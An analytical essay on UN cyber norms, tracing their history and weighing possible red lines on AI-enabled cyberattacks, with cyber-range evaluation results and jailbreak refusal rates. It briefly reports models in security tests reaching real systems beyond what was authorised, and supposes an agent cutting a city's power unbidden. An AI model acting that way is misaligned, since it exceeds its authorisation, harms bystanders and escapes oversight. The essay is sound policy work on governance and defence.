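# UN cyber norms as a model and a venue for red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks

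## How the UN came to have cyber norms

The UN cyber norms are eleven voluntary standards for how governments should behave in their use of digital technology. UN documents use the term "information and communications technologies", or ICTs, instead of "cyber". Experts from twenty governments drafted the standards in 2015, and the UN General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by them. Since 2026, member states have had a permanent forum for discussing them, the Global Mechanism. None of the eleven mentions AI. They might still support a limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks, meaning hostile cyber operations in which AI does a substantial part of the work, but that depends a good deal on what kind of agreement they are and how governments reached it.

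### Norms, binding rules and red lines

A binding rule of international law is one that a state has accepted by treaty, or that has developed from the settled practice of states that regard it as law. The UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force is the best-known example. A state that breaks a binding rule commits an "internationally wrongful act". It has to stop, and the injured state can claim reparation.

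A voluntary norm creates no such obligation. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which set out the eleven norms, says that norms set standards for responsible behaviour and let the international community assess what states do and intend. A government that ignores a norm has more or less gone back on its word, and other governments can point that out. The report also says that norms are not meant to restrict or ban anything that international law otherwise allows. Taken at face value, this means a norm could not forbid a new form of attack that the law permits, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use norms that way. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), by a later group, adds that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other" but keeps the earlier caveat.

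"Red line" is a term from the debate over AI and has no fixed meaning in UN cyber diplomacy. It refers to a limit on the use, behaviour or release of AI that its proponents want nobody ever to cross. The term leaves the limit's legal form open. Governments could ban some class of AI-enabled attack in a treaty, or they could add the ban to the UN's list as a twelfth norm. States would have no legal duty to obey a twelfth norm, even if it were worded as an absolute ban.

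### From a Russian draft to eleven norms

Eight temporary bodies held the negotiations before the permanent forum existed. Six were Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small groups drawn from selected states, and two were Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs), which any member state could join.

| Years | Body | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | First GGE | Experts from 15 states | No agreed report |
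| 2009–10 | Second GGE | Experts from 15 states | Call for talks on norms |
| 2012–13 | Third GGE | Experts from 15 states | Agreement that international law applies |
| 2014–15 | Fourth GGE | Experts from 20 states | The eleven norms |
| 2016–17 | Fifth GGE | Experts from 25 states | No agreed report |
| 2019–21 | Sixth GGE | Experts from 25 states | Guidance on implementing each norm |
| 2019–21 | First OEWG | All member states | Reaffirmation of the norms |
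| 2021–25 | Second OEWG | All member states | Agreement on a permanent forum |
| 2026 on | Global Mechanism | All member states | Work under way |

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a draft resolution in the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that handles disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. In the resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (UN General Assembly, 1999), member states voiced concern that information technologies could be used for purposes at odds with international stability. The Assembly also invited governments to submit their views, including on whether to develop international principles. The resolution set up no body and proposed no rules. Similar resolutions followed every year, according to a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office, *Developments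 in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (UNODA, 2019).

A GGE works by consensus, so one expert can block its report, and the first group failed to agree on one in 2005. Its members had considered whether to discuss the content of information as well as the infrastructure that carries it. Russia and China prefer the term "information security", which can cover what people read and write online, while Western governments mostly mean the safety of networks and machines when they discuss security. This disagreement has affected the talks ever since.

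The second group did agree on a modest report in 2010. The experts noted a "lack of shared understanding" about norms for state use of ICTs and recommended that governments discuss them. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, Kastelic (2026) of the UN's disarmament research institute dates the start of substantive discussion of norms to this report.

Three years later, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), experts from fifteen states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with ICTs, rather than treating cyberspace as having no law until a treaty was written. They left the question of how the law applies for further study, and much of it remains in dispute. They also used "norms" loosely, to cover both existing legal duties,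 such as the duty not to use proxies for wrongful acts, and things that states merely ought to do. In 2015 the next group gave international law its own chapter and kept the norms as a separate, voluntary list. Kastelic observes that delegates still tend to conflate the two.

That list has eleven items, lettered (a) to (k). They range from reporting software flaws responsibly to not damaging another country's critical infrastructure (the systems that provide essential services such as power and water). Only three describe something that states should not do. The other eight are about cooperation, protection and good practice, so the list looks less like a set of prohibitions than its reputation might suggest. The experts warned that developing countries might lack the capacity to implement some of the norms immediately. They also wrote that "additional norms could be developed over time".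 Later groups have repeated that sentence, and a norm on AI would have to be added on that basis.

The experts' report came from only twenty governments, which could not commit the other 173. In December 2015 the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote, welcoming the report and calling on member states to be guided by it. A stronger word than "guided" would presumably have lost support. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) stresses the weight of such endorsements, given how few states sit on a GGE. Endorsement does not turn a report into law, however. As ASIL Insights (2021), a series from the American Society of International Law, notes, GGE reports have no binding power but considerable normative influence. In the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021), the whole membership described the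 2015 resolution as an agreement by consensus to be guided by the experts' report.

### Breakdown, two parallel groups and a single forum

The next GGE was larger, with 25 members, but it ended in 2017 without consensus. According to ASIL Insights, the experts could not agree on how three bodies of law apply in cyberspace: humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict; the right of self-defence; and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps a wronged state may take in response. They probably disagreed because their governments had different aims. The United States and Britain wanted to spell out how the law of war limits cyber operations, while Russia and China thought that doing so would make cyber war look acceptable and wanted to concentrate on preventing it. The eleven norms remained in place because the Assembly had already endorsed them and states had not agreed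 on a replacement.

In December 2018 the Assembly replaced the single negotiation, for a while, with two groups on the same subject. Russia sponsored the resolution that created an OEWG, open to every member state, and the United States sponsored the one that created another GGE of 25. The 2015 endorsement had passed without a vote, but the OEWG split the Assembly, with 119 states in favour, 46 against and 14 abstaining, according to the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018). Some of the unease came from the OEWG's mandate to develop the norms further and, if necessary, "to introduce changes to them", which meant that a text negotiated over a decade could now be amended.

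The two groups reported within three months of each other, and their reports did not conflict. The OEWG finished first, on 12 March 2021. Its members reaffirmed the existing framework and recommended that states survey their own efforts to carry out the norms. This gave the norms a broader basis than the 2015 resolution, which was adopted without a vote, because every state could now take part in the discussions and object. Some delegations wanted new legally binding obligations, but that idea lacked general agreement, and the chair recorded it in a separate summary.

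The GGE finished its work on 28 May. Its experts left the eleven norms unchanged and wrote an explanation of each, with examples of how a government might put it into practice. UN documents call these explanations an "additional layer of understanding" or guidance on implementation. The General Assembly welcomed the report by consensus that December.

The Assembly created a second OEWG on 31 December 2020, before either of the parallel groups had reported, and gave it until 2025. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Introduction*, count 3,210 statements by states across its eleven sessions, all under one chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Much of the discussion was about whether the eleven existing norms were enough. Most of the states that spoke on norms in 2023 held that they were, and that governments should focus on implementing them. A smaller number, including Iran, Pakistan and Nicaragua,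 argued that voluntary norms were inadequate to the threat, and Russia and several allies put forward a concept for a binding convention. Kastelic notes that no state went on record as opposing the norms outright, though a few questioned their legitimacy or effectiveness.

AI became part of this argument in 2024, when Gafoor invited proposals for specific new norms and some of the states and outside organisations that responded proposed norms on AI. No new norm had enough support to be included in the final report, which the group adopted on 11 July 2025 and which was published as the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). In it, the group's members agreed only that proposals for new norms were still under discussion and that developing norms and implementing old ones "could take place in parallel". Proponents of an AI norm can therefore keep proposing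 one, but the group added no norms during its five-year mandate, despite an explicit instruction to consider additional rules.

The working group did agree on a permanent forum to succeed it. Every earlier body had a temporary mandate, so states had to decide again who should meet, and about what, each time one ended. France had led a proposal for a programme of action with working groups, Russia wanted a permanent OEWG, and China suggested a hybrid. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, from the think tank interface, describes the compromise as closest in structure to the French plan and credits it with keeping the talks on a single track, after two groups had run in parallel from 2019 to 2021. It also links the length of the forum's 25-word title, which joins phrases from the names of those two groups, to the bargaining. The UN General Assembly endorsed the working group's report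 on 1 December 2025, again without a vote, and asked the Secretary-General in *Open-ended working group* (2025) to support the new forum's work from 2026. All 193 member states can take part. Companies, researchers and campaign groups may attend and comment if no state blocks them, but only governments negotiate and decide.

### The five subjects, and where AI comes in

The Global Mechanism has inherited an agenda of five subjects, which diplomats call pillars:

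- Threats: the dangers that states see, from ransomware to interference with undersea cables.
- Norms: the eleven voluntary standards, how to carry them out and whether to add to them.
- International law: how existing binding rules, such as those on sovereignty and the use of force, apply to cyber operations.
- Confidence-building measures: practical steps that make misunderstandings less likely, such as the directory of national contact points that the UN launched in May 2024.
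- Capacity building: training, tools and other help for states that cannot yet protect their own networks.

States discussed AI under the first of these. In the 2025 final report, they noted that AI models, including large language models, had lowered the barriers to malicious cyber activity, for instance through AI-generated malware. They also called technologies neutral in themselves and said AI could benefit security. The chapter on norms does not mention AI. Governments have thus agreed by consensus that AI adds to the threat, but have not agreed on any standard of conduct that specifically addresses it.

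Campaigners are asking governments for international red lines on AI, including on cyberattacks. The Global Mechanism is the natural UN body to approach about attacks by states, because governments already use it to discuss one another's conduct in cyberspace. It does not cover the prosecution of hackers. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (OEWG & Global Mechanism)* explains that criminal justice and police cooperation belong to a separate process, built around the UN Cybercrime Convention.

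## What a red line on AI-enabled cyberattacks could forbid

Anyone proposing a red line at the UN must first decide what it would forbid. A ban on all cyberattacks that use AI would be too broad, because security firms attack clients' networks with the clients' consent and increasingly use AI to do it. Two groups have published narrower wordings that a proponent could start from, but they forbid quite different things.

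### Two existing formulations

The older wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Participants met in Beijing in March 2024 and issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which contains five red lines. Under the one on cyberattacks, no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Because of the word "able", a system crosses this line once it has the capability, even if nobody ever uses it in an attack. The scientists would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red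 Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI.

The other wording comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its example for cyberattacks is "Prohibiting the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure." An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. A developer could build such an agent and keep it contained without crossing this line.

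The organisers have since said that the ban should cover at least three things: mass phishing for passwords by novices using AI, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. All three are attacks rather than releases, so adding them makes the ban's fairly clear wording less clear. The organisers also say that they endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so a proponent is free to redraft the wording.

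The IDAIS line is a capability limit because it restricts what an AI system is able to do. The Global Call's sentence is mainly a release limit, which restricts who may obtain a system. A use limit would restrict what people and governments do with AI, however capable it is. Neither group has proposed a use limit for cyberattacks, although the Global Call's examples include several for other subjects, such as nuclear command and mass surveillance.

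### Limits on use

A use limit binds the attacker, which in a UN text means a state. A government could extend the rule to its citizens through criminal law. A state crosses the line by carrying out a forbidden operation, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, with AI doing a substantial part of the work. Others learn of the violation afterwards, if at all. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on AI note that rules on use typically work by punishing violations after the event.

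Investigators would have to establish who was responsible, as they do for any cyber operation, and also that AI carried out much of it. Proving AI's role may be hard, because a victim who sees only the intrusion will often have no evidence of it. Anthropic could describe the AI-run espionage campaign it reported in November 2025 because the attackers were using its own model, Claude.

On the other hand, a use limit does not go out of date when models improve, and it can focus on the worst harms. In another paper, interface proposes seven "red flags" for irresponsible state cyber operations, including physical injury, arguing that the UN norms are often too unclear to prevent such conduct. But an operation that injures people is unacceptable with or without AI, so proponents of an AI-specific use limit have to explain what mentioning AI adds.

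It is harder to draft a ban that covers preparation for an attack. In March 2026, China complained about media reports that the US Department of War was discussing automated reconnaissance of Chinese power facilities with AI companies, according to *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. The reported aim was to prepare for cyberattacks in the event of conflict. A ban on AI-enabled damage would presumably cover the attacks, but it would not cover the reconnaissance, which damages nothing. A ban that did cover reconnaissance would also restrict ordinary espionage, which few capable governments are likely to give up.

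### Limits on capability

A capability limit binds developers. It involves states as regulators or as developers themselves. A model crosses the line when it passes a test threshold, so the limit's effect depends on the test and on who may run it.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how such a threshold might work. Policymakers define one boundary where a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it clearly is not, then narrow the grey area between them by working through cases. Developers must then prove that their systems stay on the acceptable side. The article says of the developers of today's language models that "probably they cannot", because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough to give a guarantee, and users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a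 model's safety training.

The best public evidence on what models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for its hardest range so far, the network of an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no weak route planted for models to find, and outside security experts had reviewed its design.

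OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier, did so in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

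These figures come with important conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the others. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection or do real damage on a live network. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, though the models had no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. AISI nevertheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

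Even with those allowances, the change since the spring is large. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the Anthropic model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast. It was the first model to complete a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) points out that it struggled against a hardened, actively defended network. The Decoder reported that a newer version of the model later completed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power and water plants, in 3 of 10 attempts.

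Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, includes a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of those rated "Hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still solved none of those rated "Elite".

### Whether models have already crossed the line

The IDAIS wording sets three conditions: the system must act autonomously, it must carry out a cyberattack, and the attack must cause serious loss. The Astra models meet the first two, at least in simulation. Nobody lost any money in AISI's test, but a real company could lose a lot if an intruder gained access to its confidential research. The wording also doesn't require the target to be well defended. On a plain reading, then, models with their safeguards off have crossed this line, and Mythos Preview had arguably done so by April.

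A developer might argue that "able" should refer to the product on sale, with its safeguards on, but a model that refuses most harmful requests is still able to carry them out. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" on its own scale, a level a model can reach by, for example, devising and executing novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. AISI's results support the rating. The public version has safeguards. OpenAI reported that the earlier Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The IDAIS scientists asked for quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, or at least rigorous testing. The higher refusal rate is a real improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through, which is hard to reconcile with "no AI system should be able".

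OpenAI's conduct at its own threshold also matters for drafting a capability limit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites OpenAI's policy as a working example because it required the company to "halt further development" of models above the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with tighter restrictions on cybersecurity help, and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. This was not necessarily a breach, since the policy was conditional, but in practice OpenAI had replaced a limit on the model's capabilities with restrictions on who could use them and for what purposes.

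A proponent could set the threshold higher. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mentions autonomous attacks on hardened critical infrastructure, and no public test has shown a model doing all of that. Zero Energy was a hardened office network, and the industrial simulation was a separate, earlier range. But models might soon reach a higher threshold too. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a November statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did. The last UN working group met for five years without adding any norms. If states negotiated a capability threshold at their usual speed, models already in use would very likely meet it by the time they agreed.

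### Limits on release

A release limit also applies mainly to developers, along with anyone who hosts or passes on their models. One clear advantage is that most releases are public. Nobody needs to trace an intrusion to learn that a company has put a model on sale or posted its parameters for download, though theft and resale are harder to detect.

Companies and governments already restrict model releases. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a group of firms and organisations that maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing, and added another 150 organisations in June. Csernatoni and Pawlak also describe a US export-control order that made Anthropic suspend access to two later models for all foreign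 nationals. The order was temporary, but it showed that a government can quickly impose a release limit on a developer within its reach.

Restraint by one developer achieves little if others do not share it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the sceptics' point that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two days before that article appeared, Anthropic itself released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher on them.

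A red line would also have to define "uncontrolled". The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot take it back. A model that the public can use only through the developer's own service, with filters and monitoring, is presumably controlled. It is unclear how good the filters must be, and a text that left this open would let each developer decide for itself. A release limit that covered only the most capable models would also miss much of the present harm, some of which comes from cheap open models already in circulation. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks since September largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial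 models.

### The dual-use objection

A hospital and a blackmailer can use the same program to search the hospital's software for flaws, the hospital to fix them and the blackmailer to exploit them. Critics of capability limits argue that a ban would take the program away from both, and in practice mostly from the hospital, since the blackmailer is breaking the law anyway. Anthropic followed this reasoning in Project Glasswing, giving defenders the model early so that they could repair their software before similar capabilities spread.

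A red line that allowed AI to find flaws but forbade it to carry out attacks could still restrict defensive work. Security teams rehearse complete attacks on their own networks, a practice called red teaming, and a model that can do this from start to finish is useful to them for the same reason it is useful to a criminal. The NCSC also found that attackers were using software originally designed for red teaming.

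Others accept that attackers and defenders use the same skill but deny that they benefit from it equally. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported mixed evidence at that point. Software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC did report a marked rise in attacks, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The victims had not fixed flaws that were already known, so a better tool for finding flaws would evidently have done little for them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends tools, money and expertise for open-source projects, small businesses and the operators of old industrial equipment,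 such as municipal water systems.

I would not conclude from this that a capability limit survives the objection.

The tools the NCSC described gave attackers "no new capability", only more speed and persistence at a lower price, so a capability threshold set anywhere near the most advanced models would not have covered them. A limit on use would cover attacks made with any model, and would still let a hospital test its own network, since that is not an attack.

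### Requiring human authorisation

A fourth option would regulate the decision to attack rather than models or their release. A state would promise not to let an AI system carry out an operation with serious effects, such as on a power grid, unless a responsible person had approved it. China and the United States agreed on a similar principle in 2024, that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and campaigners want the same for other lethal weapons. The Beijing scientists' red line on self-copying systems includes a similar condition, forbidding copying without "explicit human approval and assistance", but their red line on cyberattacks does not.

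The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed session in December 2025 at which 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. For AI systems that run critical infrastructure, one proposal would let AI recommend actions but never execute them without human intervention. The experts' list for cyber operations did not include human authorisation, but extending the principle to attacks on infrastructure seems a small step.

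This limit binds the state conducting the operation, which crosses it if the operation has serious effects that no responsible person approved. Speed is a weak excuse for not getting approval. If a model takes 15 hours to break in, an official has time to approve the last, damaging step, even if nobody could sensibly approve every earlier command. The approval would also have to set boundaries for the model. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. People had authorised those tests, but presumably not the intrusions.

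Verification is the weak point, because a victim can examine the malicious code but not the attacker's chain of command, and the records of who approved what will be secret. Participants in the London session said that with military AI, too, it will always be hard to tell whether a human is reviewing a machine's decision or "rubber-stamping" it. They also expected governments to cite national security and claim that superficial oversight was enough.

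A promise to require human approval could still be useful once investigators have traced an attack to a state. The government could not blame a runaway system without admitting that it broke the promise, and if it said that somebody had approved the attack, it would be accepting responsibility. This works only if the government admits involvement, and many simply deny it.

A rule that forbids unapproved attacks on power grids also carries a political risk, because it may seem to permit approved ones. Russia and China raised much the same objection in the 2017 talks on the law of war. Proponents would do better to add a requirement for human authorisation to a ban on the worst attacks than to propose it alone.

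### Which limits states could adopt

Russell and others suggest in a World Economic Forum article that a good red line has three properties. The forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable (clarity), a violation is a severe harm that most people would plainly reject (obvious unacceptability), and the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times (universality). The ratings below are judgements of how well the four options meet these tests, and a reader could reasonably move several ratings up or down a step.

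| Option | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality | Could a body of states adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use limit: no AI-enabled attacks that disrupt essential services | Medium: the harm is visible, AI's part in it often is not | High | Medium: states will want exceptions in war | Yes, as a promise about their own conduct |
| Capability limit: no system able to carry out seriously harmful attacks autonomously | Medium: testable, but only against a chosen threshold | Low: defenders want the same skill | Low: the threshold ages quickly | Unlikely, since models have arguably crossed it |
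| Release limit: no uncontrolled release of dangerous agents | Medium: releases are visible, "uncontrolled" is vague | Medium: open release has defenders | Low: few countries host the developers | Only as a promise to regulate companies |
| Human authorisation: no serious effects without a person's approval | Low: easy to state, very hard to check | High | High: it can apply in peace and war | Yes, as a promise about their own conduct |

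The last column matters most at the UN, because governments there negotiate over their own conduct. A state can promise not to use AI to shut down another country's hospitals and to have a person approve any operation with serious effects. Most of the 193 members have neither an advanced model nor staff who could test one, but they could still make both promises. Under a capability limit, those members would have to set a technical threshold for a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, and the US and Chinese governments would have good reason to object.

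A release limit falls somewhere in between. States could agree to require safeguards before companies on their territory release models with dangerous cyber skills, and the US order against Anthropic suggests that at least one state has the means to do so. But this would be a promise to regulate, and it would matter most from the few countries where the developers are based. The most promising candidate for a forum of all member states is therefore a use limit that forbids AI-enabled attacks on essential services and requires human authorisation for other operations with serious effects. It would not directly restrain criminals, who carry out many of the attacks that hospitals and companies suffer.

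## Which state attacks the existing norms already cover

A ban on AI-enabled attacks on essential services would partly repeat a commitment governments have already made. Under UN norms dating from 2015, states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure, with no exception for attacks by AI. But the commitment covers an operation only if it meets several conditions, and some of the operations that worry governments most do not.

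### The eleven norms

Shortened to a line each, the norms ask states to:

- (a) cooperate on measures that make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and prevent harmful practices;
- (b) weigh all relevant information about an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution;
- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving ICTs;
- (d) consider how best to share information and prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of ICTs;
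- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
- (f) not damage or impair critical infrastructure through ICT activity that breaks international law;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) take reasonable steps to keep ICT supply chains secure, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
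- (j) encourage responsible reporting of software flaws, and share information on remedies;
- (k) not harm another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use their own for malicious activity abroad.

A state's own attacks come mainly under norms (f) and (k). Norms (c), (i) and (j) have more to do with criminals and companies, and (b) and (h) with what governments do after an attack.

### Norm (f), phrase by phrase

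The short version of norm (f) omits most of the important wording. Under the full version, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" ICT activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use and operation to provide services to the public. The 2021 UN implementation guidance gives examples of critical infrastructure but defines none of these four phrases.

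In norm (f), "conduct" covers what a government's own agencies and armed forces do. "Knowingly support" covers help to others, such as a hacking group that gets its tools or target list from an intelligence service. The word "knowingly" excludes a government that supplied a tool without knowing what the recipient would do with it. Norm (f) also doesn't cover a government that merely tolerates hackers on its territory, though norm (c) may apply.

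Norm (f) covers only attacks that breach international law, and this condition excludes more attacks than any other. In war, a power station that supplies an enemy's army can be a lawful target for a cyber operation, just as it can for a bomb. A state may also claim that it was defending itself or taking a countermeasure against an earlier wrong. If the claim is right, the norm does not apply, however many people lose power. Governments also disagree about what international law forbids in cyberspace, so they can accept the norm's wording and still disagree about which attacks it covers.

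The phrase "intentionally damages" excludes accidents and probably carelessness. The text does not specify whose intention counts or how anyone would establish it. The phrase also requires damage, so it does not cover an intruder who looks around a system and leaves.

"Otherwise impairs" closes part of that gap. It would cover an attacker who blacks out a city by opening circuit breakers remotely, without breaking any equipment. The impairment has to affect services to the public, which excludes systems that serve only an army or a ministry. It is less clear whether the impairment also has to be intentional. In the English text, "intentionally" comes before "damages" and could apply to both verbs or only to the first, and the 2021 guidance repeats the wording without settling the matter. Applying it to both is probably more natural, since "otherwise" suggests that the drafters meant another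 way of doing the same deliberate harm, but a victim of an accidental outage would have some basis for arguing the opposite.

Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The guidance mentions healthcare, energy, water, finance, transport and elections, among others, and adds that omitting a sector does not condone attacks on it. This helps victims, although an attacker could plausibly claim not to have known that a target was critical if the state has never published its designations.

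### Why lawful attacks stay outside

The second working group's *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) repeats the experts' caveat that norms do not prohibit otherwise lawful action. The caveat changes little for norm (f), which already contains the same condition, but it matters more for any new norm. If states adopted a twelfth norm against AI-enabled attacks on power grids and deliberately left out the words "contrary to its obligations under international law", a government that thought its attack lawful could still cite the general caveat, which all 193 member states have accepted.

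Proponents of a new norm can answer with the same paragraph of the report, where states agreed that norms give "additional specific guidance on what constitutes responsible State behaviour". On that basis, a government could act lawfully but irresponsibly, so a new norm could make an attack more politically damaging to the attacker even if it remained legal.

Norm (f) therefore seems to add little as a prohibition, because everything it covers was already unlawful. It does single out one kind of unlawful operation for condemnation, and governments can join in even if their legal reasons differ. The 2021 guidance also encourages governments to put any operation that may affect another state's critical infrastructure through "comprehensive review and oversight". States that took this guidance seriously would have to examine their own plans before an attack, which goes beyond the norm itself.

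### Norm (k) and emergency response teams

Emergency response teams, many of them government bodies, help a country contain cyber incidents and recover from them. Norm (k) protects their information systems from other states. In return, governments should not use the teams for "malicious international activity". Medics in war have similar protection, which they lose if they fight.

Norm (k) comes closest of the norms to an unconditional ban on a type of attack, because it omits the phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law". It also doesn't require effects on the public, so a state that sent AI agents to disable a response team's computers just before a larger attack would breach it even if the larger attack never came. The general caveat about lawful action still applies, at least formally, and the words "activity to harm" suggest that accidental harm would not count as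 a breach. According to the United Nations guidance, many states also classify their response teams as critical infrastructure, in which case norm (f) may apply as well.

The second half of norm (k) could become hard to apply as response teams adopt AI themselves. If a team's defensive agent traced an attack to a server abroad, broke in and shut it down, the team would call this defence, but the country hosting the server might call it malicious. The guidance suggests that states publicly declare they will not use their teams for malicious purposes, but it does not define "malicious".

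Norm (k) is still a useful precedent for drafting a red line. It protects a small, recognisable group of targets because of what they do, and governments accepted it without the legal condition that weakens norm (f).

### What changes when AI carries out the attack

None of this depends on the attacker's tools. Norm (f) concerns "ICT activity", and an AI agent moving through a network is ICT activity just as malware written by a person is. If a government would breach the norm by having its hackers shut down a water plant, it would also breach the norm by having an AI agent do it. Using AI also doesn't bring an operation under the norm if the same operation by human hackers would fall outside it.

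This neutrality has kept the norms usable for more than a decade, but it also makes it easy for opponents of an AI norm to argue that the existing text already covers the attack. They are mostly right about a deliberate attack on a clear target. Their argument is weaker when an agent makes its own choices.

An official might order an AI agent to disrupt a rival's arms production and let it choose the targets. The agent finds that the factories share a power supply with a nearby city, and shuts off the power. The official wanted disruption but never chose the grid, and may not have thought of it. One could look for the intention in the order, which was broad enough to include the grid, or in the official's mind, where there may have been none. Knowledge raises a similar problem. A government that lends an agent to an allied militia knows that it is supporting an attack, but may not know what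 the target is.

Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that international law is moving away from such questions. It may be impossible to reconstruct an AI system's reasons, so Marques would judge an operation by its effects, whether the state's conduct caused them, and whether the state could reasonably have foreseen them. This standard is sensible for AI agents, but Marques describes it as a gradual shift in binding law, and norm (f) still contains the word "intentionally". States would have to agree to read the word more broadly or write a new norm without it.

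Foreseeability also matters for damage beyond the target. The Stuxnet malware was reportedly aimed at particular industrial control systems but spread well outside them, without any AI of today's kind. An agent that improvises its route can reach systems its operators never considered, such as a supplier's network that a hospital also uses. Marques would hold a state responsible for such spread if it had deployed the agent without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision.

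Speed and scale are less of a problem for the wording of norm (f) than for the "comprehensive review and oversight" in the guidance. The norm sets no minimum size, so a thousand small outages count as much as one large one. But while a government lawyer can review a plan of attack, they cannot review thousands of separate decisions by agents while the attack is under way. Csernatoni and Pawlak illustrate the possible numbers with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where some 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each. Proponents of requiring human authorisation for serious effects could present it as a way to carry out guidance that states have already welcomed, which states may accept more readily than a new norm.

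### The binding law underneath

A government has to look at four sets of rules to decide whether an operation meets norm (f)'s legal condition. States agree that the first three apply to cyberspace, and their disagreement is almost entirely about how they apply.

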